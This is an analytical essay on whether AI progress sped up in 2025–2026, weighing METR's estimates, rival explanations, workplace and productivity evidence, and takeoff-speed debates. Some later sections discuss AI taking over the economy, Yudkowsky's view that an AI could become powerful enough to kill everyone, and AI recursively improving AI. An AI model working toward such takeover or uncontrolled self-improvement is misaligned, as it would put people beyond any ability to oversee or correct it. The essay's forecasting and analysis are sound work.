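The timing roughly supports METR's view. Anthropic's test scores began to rise faster around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code for hours without help. Early in 2026, Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research work from start to finish. Rodriguez reports that by August it did about a quarter, still under human supervision.

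Code output gives a rough estimate of the effect on researchers. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) started from the finding that Anthropic's staff now produce eight times as much code per person. The simplest of his formulas is

uplift = M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If β is a half, the uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.8, so a researcher gets almost three times as much done. It would be 2 if coding had taken only a third of the time. The formula assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If half of it were padding, M would be 4 and the uplift 2.

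Staff surveys give far larger numbers. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

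OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep coding agents for three months. If six people with agents are worth ten without, each person's output has risen by a factor of about 1.7, a small fraction of 12. The choice is still hypothetical, but the question is more useful because it makes people weigh the tools against something they value.

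Data in the same OpenAI report support the company's view that automation was not the main cause of its falling loss. In March 2026, its agents completed an estimated 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and by October they completed 46%. OpenAI's loss had begun to fall faster by February, and the research behind those models must have started earlier, when agents could do less. Automation may explain more of the progress that follows, but even in October, agents succeeded at only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models to users, compared with 79% of those that involved monitoring a training run.

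AI's help also has to keep growing to have a lasting effect. Under the research equation, the effect of a one-off doubling of effort wears off. If effort grows fivefold a year and λ is 1, progress would be only 1.5 times as fast as before three months after the doubling, and 1.1 times as fast after a year. The effect of a fixed amount of help from AI would fade in the same way. METR had expected no large acceleration, because of these diminishing returns and because progress depends so much on compute. To keep progress 1.9 times as fast for a whole year, total research effort would have to grow about 21-fold instead of fivefold. This is demanding, but it fits METR's view that AI's share has been rising.

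### More compute and more money

METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, which rules out the simplest rival explanation. But researchers also use compute to run experiments, and the economist Karthik Tadepalli has suggested that more compute for experiments could explain part of the speed-up.

How much of METR's 80% this could displace depends on how research combines people and machines. Suppose both matter equally:

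speed of progress = (researchers' output)^0.5 × (compute for experiments)^0.5

where each quantity is measured relative to what the old rate of progress required. For progress to be 1.9 times as fast, the two have to multiply to 1.9², or 3.6. If the extra output per researcher comes entirely from AI, the acceleration divides as follows, with shares on a logarithmic scale:

| Compute for experiments | Researchers' output | Share due to AI |
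|---|---|---|
| 1.0× | 3.6× | 100% |
| 1.3× | 2.8× | 80% |
| 2.0× | 1.8× | 46% |
| 3.6× | 1.0× | 0% |

METR's 80% corresponds to researchers who get 2.8 times as much done, the same as Kwa's estimate from code. The match is partly luck, since both calculations use a round figure of a half. But the table shows that the 80% is sensitive to the amount of compute. If Anthropic had doubled its compute for experiments relative to the old path, AI would account for less than half of the acceleration. METR saw figures on compute in many areas, so it could probably judge which row is closest to the truth, but readers of the public report cannot.

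AI's help and the extra compute also make each other more useful. In the 80% row, progress is 1.9 times the old rate. Without AI's help it would be 1.1 times, and without the extra compute it would be 1.7 times. This is why the two losses, 0.8 and 0.2, add up to more than the total gain of 0.9. A researcher with Claude can try ten ideas instead of one, but only with enough chips to run them.

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano propose a broader version of this explanation, in which companies spend more on everything. Companies did have more money to spend. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8× in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so part of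 the rise in the combined rate came from Anthropic's growing share of the total.

More revenue buys more compute and staff, but better models also bring in more revenue, so revenue and model quality would rise together whichever came first. By the calculation above, the effect of a single increase in spending would have faded within a year. METR similarly doubts that a wave of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have kept the acceleration going, though any of these could have started it. Spending remains a good explanation only if it kept growing faster than before, in some area other than training compute.

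### Catching up and clearing a backlog

Anthropic's recent progress may look fast because its earlier progress was slow. The pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic was catching up through reasoning training, which OpenAI had adopted earlier. Kaplan's figures lend this some support. OpenAI's AECI rose from 127 with GPT-4o in May 2024 to 149 with o3 in April 2025, or about 24 points a year. Anthropic had fitted a trend of 13.6 points a year to its own models up to February 2026. If that was its old rate, 1.9 times that is about 26 points a year, close to OpenAI's rate while it was introducing reasoning.

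METR lists an unusually low growth rate between 2023 and 2025 as a reason its estimate might be too high. Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own past. The size of the speed-up depends heavily on the baseline. If Anthropic's normal rate had been 18 points a year instead of 13.6, the same recent progress would be only 1.4 times as fast as normal.

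But a company should stop gaining from catching up once it draws level with the leader. Claude Fable 5 took the record on Epoch AI's index in June 2026, and the unreleased models that raised METR's estimate finished training after that. Tadepalli checked the catch-up explanation against public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by the result. Catching up can plausibly explain part of the progress in late 2025 and early 2026, but it's a poor explanation for the progress in summer 2026.

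A related explanation fits OpenAI better. An online commenter, gw, suggests that two years of delayed research and scaling arrived together. This would produce a loss curve like the one observed, which stayed flat for almost three years and then fell steeply. OpenAI gives much the same cause in its footnote about long-term investment. The comment on *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* had predicted that gigawatt data centres, such as OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, would be finished in 2026. A company that had focused on reasoning while it waited for them would then have had many pretraining improvements to use at once.

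Anthropic fits this pattern less well, because its loss kept falling before 2026. METR thinks this may partly explain why the change in Anthropic's loss curve is less obvious. The two curves are based on different test data, so their levels cannot be compared.

### Could the acceleration be a measurement artefact?

Toby Ord doubts the shape of OpenAI's loss curve. A change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may have distorted it. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI used one method for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and another from GPT-4o onwards, and may not have corrected for the change. If each new token holds 5% more text, an equally good model will have a loss per token about 5% higher. GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would then equal about 0.86 on the old scale, a clear improvement on GPT-4's 0.91.

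Such an error would hide progress between 2023 and 2024 and so exaggerate the later speed-up. It would not affect the fall during 2026 as long as the newer models all use the same tokens. Microsoft tested its own base model, MAI-2, on OpenAI's data with the same tokens and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This gives some reassurance that the test works on another company's model, though OpenAI admits that the sample is small. The sample also consists of one company's code, which may not represent text in general.

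Like the ECI, the AECI also has no natural unit, a problem that *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares to the spacing of IQ scores. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that Anthropic may also tune its models to the tests it uses internally, which would raise their AECI above what an outside tester would find.

METR thinks the index also sometimes understates real progress. Scores on mathematics tests, for example, have not been rising much faster, although models have begun to solve famous open problems. As with the ECI, METR is less certain that progress has sped up on work that is harder to check.

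### A level jump, a slope change or both?

Ord's other objection concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. This model came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring a one-off gain. When Ord allows for that gain, the remaining trend is only 1.4 times as fast as the old one.

According to Anthropic's own figures, Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old AECI trend line, which rose by 13.6 points a year. If progress over the whole year was 1.9 times as fast, the AECI rose by about 25.8 points, 12.2 more than under the old trend. Subtracting a 5.8-point jump leaves 20 points, or about 1.5 times the old rate, which is close to Ord's figure. The jump would account for almost half of the extra progress.

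Mythos Preview's score alone is not enough to tell whether there was a jump or the trend had become steeper. If the slope had become 1.9 times as steep in October 2025, the best model would have been about 6 points above the old line by April, almost exactly where Mythos Preview was. Claude Opus 4.7, from a smaller class of model, came out shortly afterwards and was only 1 point above the old line. It should have been higher if better research methods had lifted all of Anthropic's models equally, which suggests that Mythos Preview owed much of its lead to its size.

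It is unclear how much larger the training run was. *Over eight months of progress in two* guesses that it used about 10^27 calculations, which would be roughly on the industry's trend but might be well above Anthropic's own. Kaplan has since disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26. If both figures are right, Mythos Preview used more than ten times as much compute as a typical Claude model. METR's statement that training compute did not grow faster can still be true, because one large run after several small ones can return a company to its long-term trend.

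The later models are the best public evidence for distinguishing a level jump from a slope change. The best model of October 2026 would still be about 6 points above the old line after a level jump alone, but about 12 points above it after a slope change. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single step at Mythos, with no other change of rate, fits the public models but not the full set that includes unreleased ones. The Anthropic data therefore probably contain both a jump in April and a steeper slope, with a lasting speed-up of about 1.5 times rather than 1.9.

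That lower figure depends on a handful of models that nobody outside the company and METR could test at the time. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris also points out that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the test scores were only the part Anthropic allowed it to publish. METR says the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Trusting METR's judgement is therefore a reason to favour a number nearer 2.

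### What would separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about 2027, and companies already collect much of the data needed to check them:

| Explanation | What should happen next | Most useful data |
|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research | Progress stays fast or gets faster, most of all in areas where agents succeed most often | Rate of progress by research area, set against the use of agents there |
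| Anthropic was catching up | Its growth falls back towards that of its rivals | Scores of all companies' internal models on the same tests |
| A backlog arrived at once | OpenAI's loss falls more slowly once the delayed work is used up | Dates when researchers first developed each improvement |
| More compute for experiments | Progress slows a few months after this compute stops growing faster | Monthly compute for experiments, separate from training |
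| More spending generally | Progress follows budgets, at every company that raised them | Spending on staff, data and chips |
| Larger training runs | Smaller models stay on the old trend | Training compute and AECI for every model |
| Measurement artefact | The break disappears on other tests | Loss per byte of text, on several shared datasets |

Loss per byte avoids the problem with tokens, because the number of bytes in a text doesn't depend on how a company splits it. Microsoft has already suggested this measure for comparisons between companies. The models should also be dated in the same way. If a chart dates released models by their launch and unreleased ones by the end of training, the newest models appear several months too early and the final slope looks too steep.

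If AI's help and compute both rose in the same months, it would be hard to tell, even from complete records, how much each contributed. To separate their effects, a company could take coding agents away from randomly chosen research projects for a few weeks, leave those projects' compute unchanged, and compare their results with those of other projects. This would slow the chosen projects considerably if OpenAI's researchers are right that losing their agents for three months would be as bad as losing 40% of their colleagues.

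## Does faster AI progress show up in work and the economy?

Higher benchmark scores affect the economy only if AI systems can complete real tasks, firms can turn that ability into products, and the products are valuable enough to raise national output. A trend can break at one stage without breaking at the next. Epoch AI noted in May 2025 that the best models could already complete hour-long benchmark tasks about half the time, yet people still wrote their own emails, most of which take less than an hour.

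### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI publishes the most detailed record of what AI agents achieve in real work. For its September 2026 report, OpenAI had an AI classifier go through researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimate how long a person would have needed for each task, and judge whether the agent succeeded. The company left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. In November, OpenAI published new estimates of how often agents finish tasks on their own:

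| Human working time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success depends heavily on the kind of work. They completed only 35% of tasks that involved launching training runs, but did much better at monitoring them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives completion rates of 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure.

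OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate to agents. If agents always completed 80% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones, increasing the share of easy tasks from 12% to 48% would raise the overall completion rate from 23% to 46% with no improvement in the agents. Such a large shift seems unlikely among tasks of similar length. The completion rate could also understate the agents' improvement, since the September report found that researchers delegated more complex work over time.

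These figures show rapid improvement, but showing a break would require comparing it with an earlier rate. The September report covers January to July, but the two reports do not form one series because the September report counts tasks as successful even when a researcher stepped in to help. This happened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

### Are real tasks far behind the benchmarks?

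In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He estimates that the length of task agents complete 80% of the time is about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The lengths he predicts from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are about six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long as his estimates.

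The two sides of this comparison measure human time differently. METR describes its task lengths as the time someone with little background would need, such as a new hire or a freelancer. OpenAI's estimates are probably for a researcher who knows the project. Naam accepts that this difference could account for a factor of up to ten. Dividing the 33-fold gap by ten leaves a factor of 3.3, or 1.7 doublings, which is about seven months of progress if horizons double every 4.3 months. The remaining gap may well be larger, because ten is the upper end of the range.

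The nine-hour prediction comes from the rule of thumb for converting index points into 80% horizons, not from a measurement. The longest 80% horizon that Naam cites from METR is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. Horizons also differ widely between benchmarks. In its January 2026 note, METR reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks.

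Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Some adjustment is reasonable, because an 80% horizon is very sensitive to such failures. If 15% of requests fail for reasons unrelated to their length, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 20% fail this way, even a perfect agent could not exceed 80%, however short the tasks. A 50% horizon is much less sensitive, because if 15% of requests fail this way, the agent needs to complete only 59% of the rest.

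Naam's more important claim is that real horizons grow much more slowly than benchmark trends imply. This can be checked roughly by fitting METR's kind of logistic curve to the OpenAI figures above, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths of the two groups of tasks:

| Horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
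| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |

Naam is right that progress looks slow at 80% success, but at 50% the same data give a doubling time close to METR's. The fitted curve uses only two points per month, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of tasks it covers. Completion rates can be compared without the curve. In October, agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, a higher rate than in March on tasks half as long. At that level of success, task length more than doubled in seven months.

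Naam's figures are therefore good evidence that a benchmark horizon of several hours doesn't mean an agent can safely be left alone for that long. They are weaker evidence that progress on real work is slow. Agents have become much better at long tasks but still fail at a fair number of short ones, and an employer who needs reliability will notice those failures more than the improvement.

### More code, but few more releases

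Software firms adopted AI early and record almost everything their developers do, so they are the best place to look for an effect on output. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers who had not. Coding activity, measured by saved changes, rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with autonomous agents.

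The amount of code written showed a clear break, but the gain shrank at each later stage. According to MIT Sloan, developers who used AI started 50% more projects but released only 30% more software. More new apps reached the main app stores, but total downloads did not rise.

The last result is hard to interpret because people have limited time for apps. A better app may take users from another, so quality could improve while downloads stay flat. Quartz (2026) notes two other limits: the study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, and autonomous agents became widely available only in mid-2025, so some of the new code may not have reached users yet.

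Firms cannot rely on developers' impressions to measure how AI affects their speed. In a METR trial that Quartz describes, developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower. METR later found signs that newer tools sped developers up, but did not consider this evidence reliable.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is based on the internal records of one software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests (proposed code changes that the company accepts). The average active developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

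Not all of this came from AI. To estimate its effect, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change in coworkers' output over the same months. Their main estimate is a 46% increase. Two stricter methods, which compare users only with people who had not yet started, give increases of about 14% and 18%, though the 18% estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. These methods may be too strict, because they assume the steep company-wide rise in early 2026 would have happened without AI.

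Developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features grew faster than routine maintenance. The company did not have to reverse a larger share of changes. But each reviewer's review workload doubled, and the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Spending per pull request on the main AI tool also rose more than tenfold between July 2025 and April 2026.

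The company's output doubled, but the break has no clear date. He and colleagues tested whether output jumped after the release of three new Claude models, and ran the same test on August 2025, when no new model came out. They found as large an effect for August as for the real release dates. Output had risen gradually as developers used the tools more, so almost any date would have looked like a turning point.

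### One slow task can hold back the rest

Demirer and colleagues explain their results with the weak-link argument that when a product needs several kinds of work, the slowest kind limits total output. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), arguing that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve" rather than by what we do well.

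Suppose half of the work on a software release is coding, which AI can do, and the other half is deciding what to build and checking the result, which only people can do. If s is the share of the original working time that people must still spend, and k is how many times faster AI makes the rest, output per hour rises by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s) / k)

With s at one half, and coding speed doubling every year, the company's output develops like this:

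| Year | Coding speed | Output per hour | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 100 | |
| 1 | 2× | 133 | 33% |
| 2 | 4× | 160 | 20% |
| 3 | 8× | 178 | 11% |
| 4 | 16× | 188 | 6% |
| 5 | 32× | 194 | 3% |

Coding improves exponentially without end, but output never reaches 200. Exponential improvement in one task produces only a one-time rise in total output, spread over a few years. If people had to do only a tenth of the work, the limit would be 1,000, and it would disappear only if they had to do none. Lasting growth therefore depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining tasks. If s, the share of work people must do, fell by 2% a year and AI did everything else instantly, output would grow by 2% a year. Aghion and colleagues similarly show that continuous automation can produce ordinary steady growth, as it may have done since the 19th century.

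Demirer and colleagues estimate that AI substitutes poorly for people in software, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. The elasticity would be 0 if neither could replace the other at all, and it is above 1 when they replace each other easily. If AI and human effort started out equally important and human effort stayed the same, even unlimited AI would raise output by only 26%. This cap is lower than in the example above because people in that example move their freed time to the remaining tasks. The cap also assumes that the elasticity stays at 0.25, but better models could raise it by learning to review code or choose projects.

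OpenAI's figures show a similar pattern. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that daily agent activity per researcher rose from half a working day to 5.7 working days between May and October 2026. OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured across the industry since late 2024. Agent activity therefore grew 11-fold, while OpenAI's trend was only 17% steeper than the industry's. But most of the period covered by OpenAI's trend came before the increase in agent activity, so a larger effect may not be visible yet.

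### Industrial robots

Robots are central to Schwab's Fourth Industrial Revolution, and their numbers go back much further than those for AI agents. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted these new installations in factories worldwide:

| Year | New industrial robots |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 221,000 |
| 2017 | 400,000 |
| 2021 | 526,000 |
| 2022 | 553,000 |
| 2023 | 541,000 |
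| 2024 | 542,000 |

Factory robot installations grew by 22% a year from 2014 to 2017, but by only 4% a year from 2017 to 2024. Any break after Schwab's book was therefore a slowdown. At the earlier rate, factories would have installed about 1.6 million robots in 2024, three times the actual number. The number in use still grew by about 9% in 2024, to 4.7 million, because factories add far more robots each year than they retire.

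In its 2025 report, the Federation forecast more than 700,000 robot installations in 2028, or growth of at least 6.6% a year. That would be faster than in recent years but well below the 2014–2017 rate. The installation data end too early to reflect the AI models of 2025 and 2026. They also cover only factory robots, so a surge in driverless cars or warehouse machines would not show up in them.

### American productivity

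American productivity shows little sign of a break so far. Output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate, but it had fallen earlier in the year, and the increase over twelve months was 1.9%. Growth has averaged about 2.1% a year since 1947, and it averaged about 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. Productivity growth has therefore recovered from a slow period without clearly leaving its long-run trend.

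In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimated that the construction of data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small for such a large investment boom because most of the money is spent on imports. Adding the extra spending that came with the rise in share prices brings the gain to about 0.6%. An economy growing at 2% a year gains that much in less than four months. The 0.6% comes from building and paying for AI, so it is weak evidence of what AI does for the firms that use it.

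Even a real productivity break would be hard to see at this level. In recent decades, yearly productivity growth has varied around its average with a standard deviation of roughly 1.5 percentage points. With that much variation, and assuming the old average is known exactly, a lasting rise of two points would take two to three years to reach the usual threshold of twice the standard error. A rise of one point would take nine years. A rise of half a point, about what the Industrial Revolution added to British labour productivity growth, would take 36 years. The absence of a visible break in 2026 therefore rules out explosive growth, but not a rise as large as the one in Britain during the Industrial Revolution.

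### The productivity J-curve

The official figures may also miss the early effects of a new technology. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that firms must first invest in, for example, new procedures, staff training and better-organised data, which statisticians mostly fail to count. Factories likewise had to change their layout before they could benefit from electric motors.

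Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. In the second year, ten of them redesign the firm's work around AI while the other 90 make 90 units. Measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the ten have produced something of lasting value. In the third year, the ten return to production and the firm makes 115 units, so measured productivity jumps by 28%. That overstates the improvement, because part of the gain is the return on an investment that nobody recorded. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

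The errors can be large. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that counting the hidden investment that accompanied computers and software would have made measured American total factor productivity 15.9% higher by the end of 2017.

A dip in productivity looks the same whether or not a rise will follow. A firm whose ten workers waste their year also reports a 10% fall. Supporters of AI can therefore read weak productivity as the start of a J-curve and strong productivity as its later part, so neither result counts against their view. Testing the theory requires evidence from individual firms. If it is right, the firms that adopted AI first should recover first.

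Kristina McElheran and colleagues looked for this pattern among American manufacturers in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025). Adoption lowered productivity at first, especially in older firms, while firms that had adopted AI before 2017 later grew faster. But the later growth was found only among firms that survived, so it overstates adopters' gains if the least successful ones closed. By contrast, at the software company that He and colleagues studied, developers' output rose by about 12% as soon as they started using AI, perhaps because coding agents fit into existing work more easily than factory systems do.

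### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021, first circulated in 2015), the Nobel laureate economist William Nordhaus asked what the economy would look like if it were approaching explosive growth. He considered two routes to such growth. On the demand side, people could spend a growing share of their income on information goods, whose production improves fastest. On the supply side, machines could replace workers so easily that each round of investment speeds up the next.

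Both routes require that the fast-improving part of the economy can easily substitute for the slow part, which is the opposite of the weak-link argument. If computers are good substitutes for everything else, their share of spending and income rises as they get cheaper, whereas with weak links it falls, as farming's did. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2% do today, because people did not eat ten times as much when farms became more productive.

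Nordhaus ran seven tests, mostly on American data, and five were negative, including the test for accelerating productivity growth. The two positive tests looked at the share of national income that goes to owners of capital and the share of information technology in the capital stock. Both shares were rising, but so slowly that any singularity would be about a century away or more.

Furman's estimates allow a partial update of Nordhaus's tests. The productivity test is still negative. Investment in data centres has probably raised information technology's share of the capital stock faster than Nordhaus projected, so that test may now point to an earlier date. But firms build data centres because they expect future profits, and idle chips would raise that share as much as chips in use. A rise in capital's share of income, together with faster productivity growth, would be much stronger evidence,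 because idle chips earn nothing.

### Do people and organisations set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. But they argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on how fast people and institutions change. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In Newsroom America, Kapoor said he was not surprised that models did worse on open-ended tasks in METR's latest evaluations.

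Evidence from software firms largely supports the view that AI takes time to change how people work. The company studied by He and colleagues set a public target and gave its staff AI tools with no spending limits, yet it needed ten months to double its output. Developers took an average of about nine months of use to double their own output. If adoption is that slow among programmers with so much encouragement, it will probably be slower in hospitals and government offices.

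The strongest reply is that a sufficiently capable AI system can do much of the adapting itself. Offices had to reorganise around computers because computers could do only what somebody had specified. An agent that can read a firm's existing documents, use its software and ask questions needs less reorganisation, much like a new employee. New firms could also build their work around AI from the start and take customers from slower rivals. The software company's records give some support to this, since AI raised output by 44% in code projects begun since 2022 but by only about 12% in older ones. The newer projects also used more modern programming languages, which may explain part of the difference.

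The reply is most convincing for AI research, which takes place in a few companies with strong reasons to adapt quickly. A break could happen there before the rest of the economy adapts. But even there, people do the work that is hardest to automate. OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although pretraining researchers had developed some of theirs with Codex, the company's coding agent. One pretraining researcher still felt better than the agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all confident that this would last.

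## What do forecasters expect, and what would they count as a break?

Economic data may take years to confirm a break, so some forecasters have tried to define one in advance. They often use the word "takeoff" for AI's move from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. As AI Impacts recounts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classed a takeoff as slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. These categories don't specify when a takeoff begins and ends, so two people could agree on everything that happened and still disagree about how fast the takeoff was.

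### A test based on world output

In 2018, Paul Christiano proposed a more exact test. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, whereas world output now takes about 25 years to double. Even Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore be a far larger break than the Industrial Revolution.

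*A slow takeoff might still look fast* objects that AI could improve gradually for years but barely affect total output until just before it takes over the economy. In his reply, Christiano treats total output as the sum of human and AI output. In the table, human output stays at 100 while AI output triples or quadruples every year.

| Year | Total if AI output triples | Total if AI output quadruples |
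|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 100 |
| 1 | 104 | 101 |
| 2 | 111 | 103 |
| 3 | 133 | 113 |
| 4 | 200 | 150 |
| 5 | 400 | 300 |

In both cases, the first one-year doubling of total output comes between years 4 and 5. If AI output triples, the total has almost doubled over the previous four years, and ordinary growth in human output would make up the difference, so takeoff narrowly passes the test for being slow. If AI output quadruples, the total has risen by only half over those four years, so takeoff is fast. Both columns follow smooth curves, with no jump in the technology.

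The result therefore depends on whether AI output grows faster or slower than about 3× a year. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 4.7× in 2025, though such growth usually slows as an industry gets larger. Christiano also expects people and AI to be more productive together than apart, which would spread the gains over more years. He nevertheless raised his estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%. He put most of that probability on outcomes close to the boundary, and gave a truly sudden jump less than a 10% chance.

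### Small improvements or a missing ingredient

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, expects a sudden jump. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, he predicted that economic growth would stay near its usual rate until an AI became powerful enough to kill everyone. In his view, the economy would not first double over four years, partly because regulators would keep weaker systems out of most of it.

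Christiano's case starts from competition. Before anyone can build an extremely powerful AI, someone can build a slightly worse one that would still be very valuable. If a company would pay a large sum for the final system, another would have paid half as much six months earlier for a system that could already transform whole industries. Developers look hard for ways to make their products more useful, so they are unlikely to leave a cheap and enormous improvement undiscovered until the end.

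Yudkowsky argues that a system with 95% of the technology may have less than 10% of the effect. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes, for example, did not fly under power at all. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with most of its ideas handled even a tenth as many transactions. Historians can always find precursors in hindsight, but those precursors may have had too little effect for anyone to notice at the time.

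Both men accept that technologies have precursors, but they disagree about how useful the precursors to advanced AI will be. Yudkowsky's examples show that a missing part can make a machine useless, but they are weaker evidence about language models, which already earn money at every level of ability.

### What chimpanzees suggest about AI

Yudkowsky's favourite example is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Natural selection made fairly small changes to an ape's brain, and the result could do mathematics and build spacecraft. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second increase changed the world. Yudkowsky concludes that some designs for a mind generalise far more widely than similar designs, and that AI developers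 could stumble on one.

Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology. Something nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly once it starts to matter. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that makes excellent products for years without a sales department, then sets one up and sells millions. AI developers, by contrast, select for useful ability all the time.

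The timescale is less favourable to Christiano's view. Humans and chimpanzees separated about 7 million years ago, which is 1.4% of the 500 million years since complex animals became common. The same share of the history of AI, counted from 1955, is about a year. Astral Codex Ten admits that this comparison is very forced, but it shows how a change that biologists would call gradual could seem sudden to a government.

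AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* examines the chimpanzee argument and about ten others. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work.) The paper accepts Christiano's reply and adds that human success may owe more to language and shared knowledge than to individual brains. It also doubts that intelligence depends on one simple algorithm, because many simple, valuable inventions have not caused large jumps. None of the arguments persuades AI Impacts that a jump is much more likely than the low base rate for other technologies suggests, but it considers the question open.

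This assessment seems right about the analogies, which support either side depending on which ones a person chooses. But the argument that AI will improve itself rests on a mechanism, not an analogy. AI Impacts was unconvinced by that argument too, because feedback loops are common and few come to dominate the world, but said a quantitative model showing very fast growth could change its mind.

### Continuous progress can still be very fast

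A fast takeoff does not need a discontinuity. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses "discontinuity" only for a sudden jump in AI's abilities or in their rate of improvement, which it treats as a switch to a new growth mode. If a single hyperbolic curve describes the whole period, progress is "continuous, but fast". In trend terms, such growth is superexponential but has no break.

Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of advanced AI, built a model of AI progress for Open Philanthropy. He predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Systems well beyond human ability would follow within another year. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten article about the model, compares this kind of change to the slopes of Mount Everest, which are continuous but dangerously steep.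 Each step is gradual, but the whole change would take less time than many governments need to pass and enforce a major law.

A smooth curve can also have sudden effects. In another example from Astral Codex Ten, an AI's ability triples every year on a scale like IQ. The rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor research paper, while the rise from 66 to 200, at the same growth rate, transforms society.

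### When AI does the research

Most forecasters who expect a fast takeoff rely on one mechanism, in which AI improves AI. The research equation shows when this would produce acceleration. Let A be the quality of AI software and S the research effort that goes into improving it. If AI systems do all the research, better software means more or better researchers, so suppose S rises in proportion to A. The equation then becomes

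growth rate of A = θ · A^λ · A^(−β) = θ · A^(λ − β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Forecasters usually combine them in the ratio r = λ/β, which is the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles once. As the software improves, its growth rate rises if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1.

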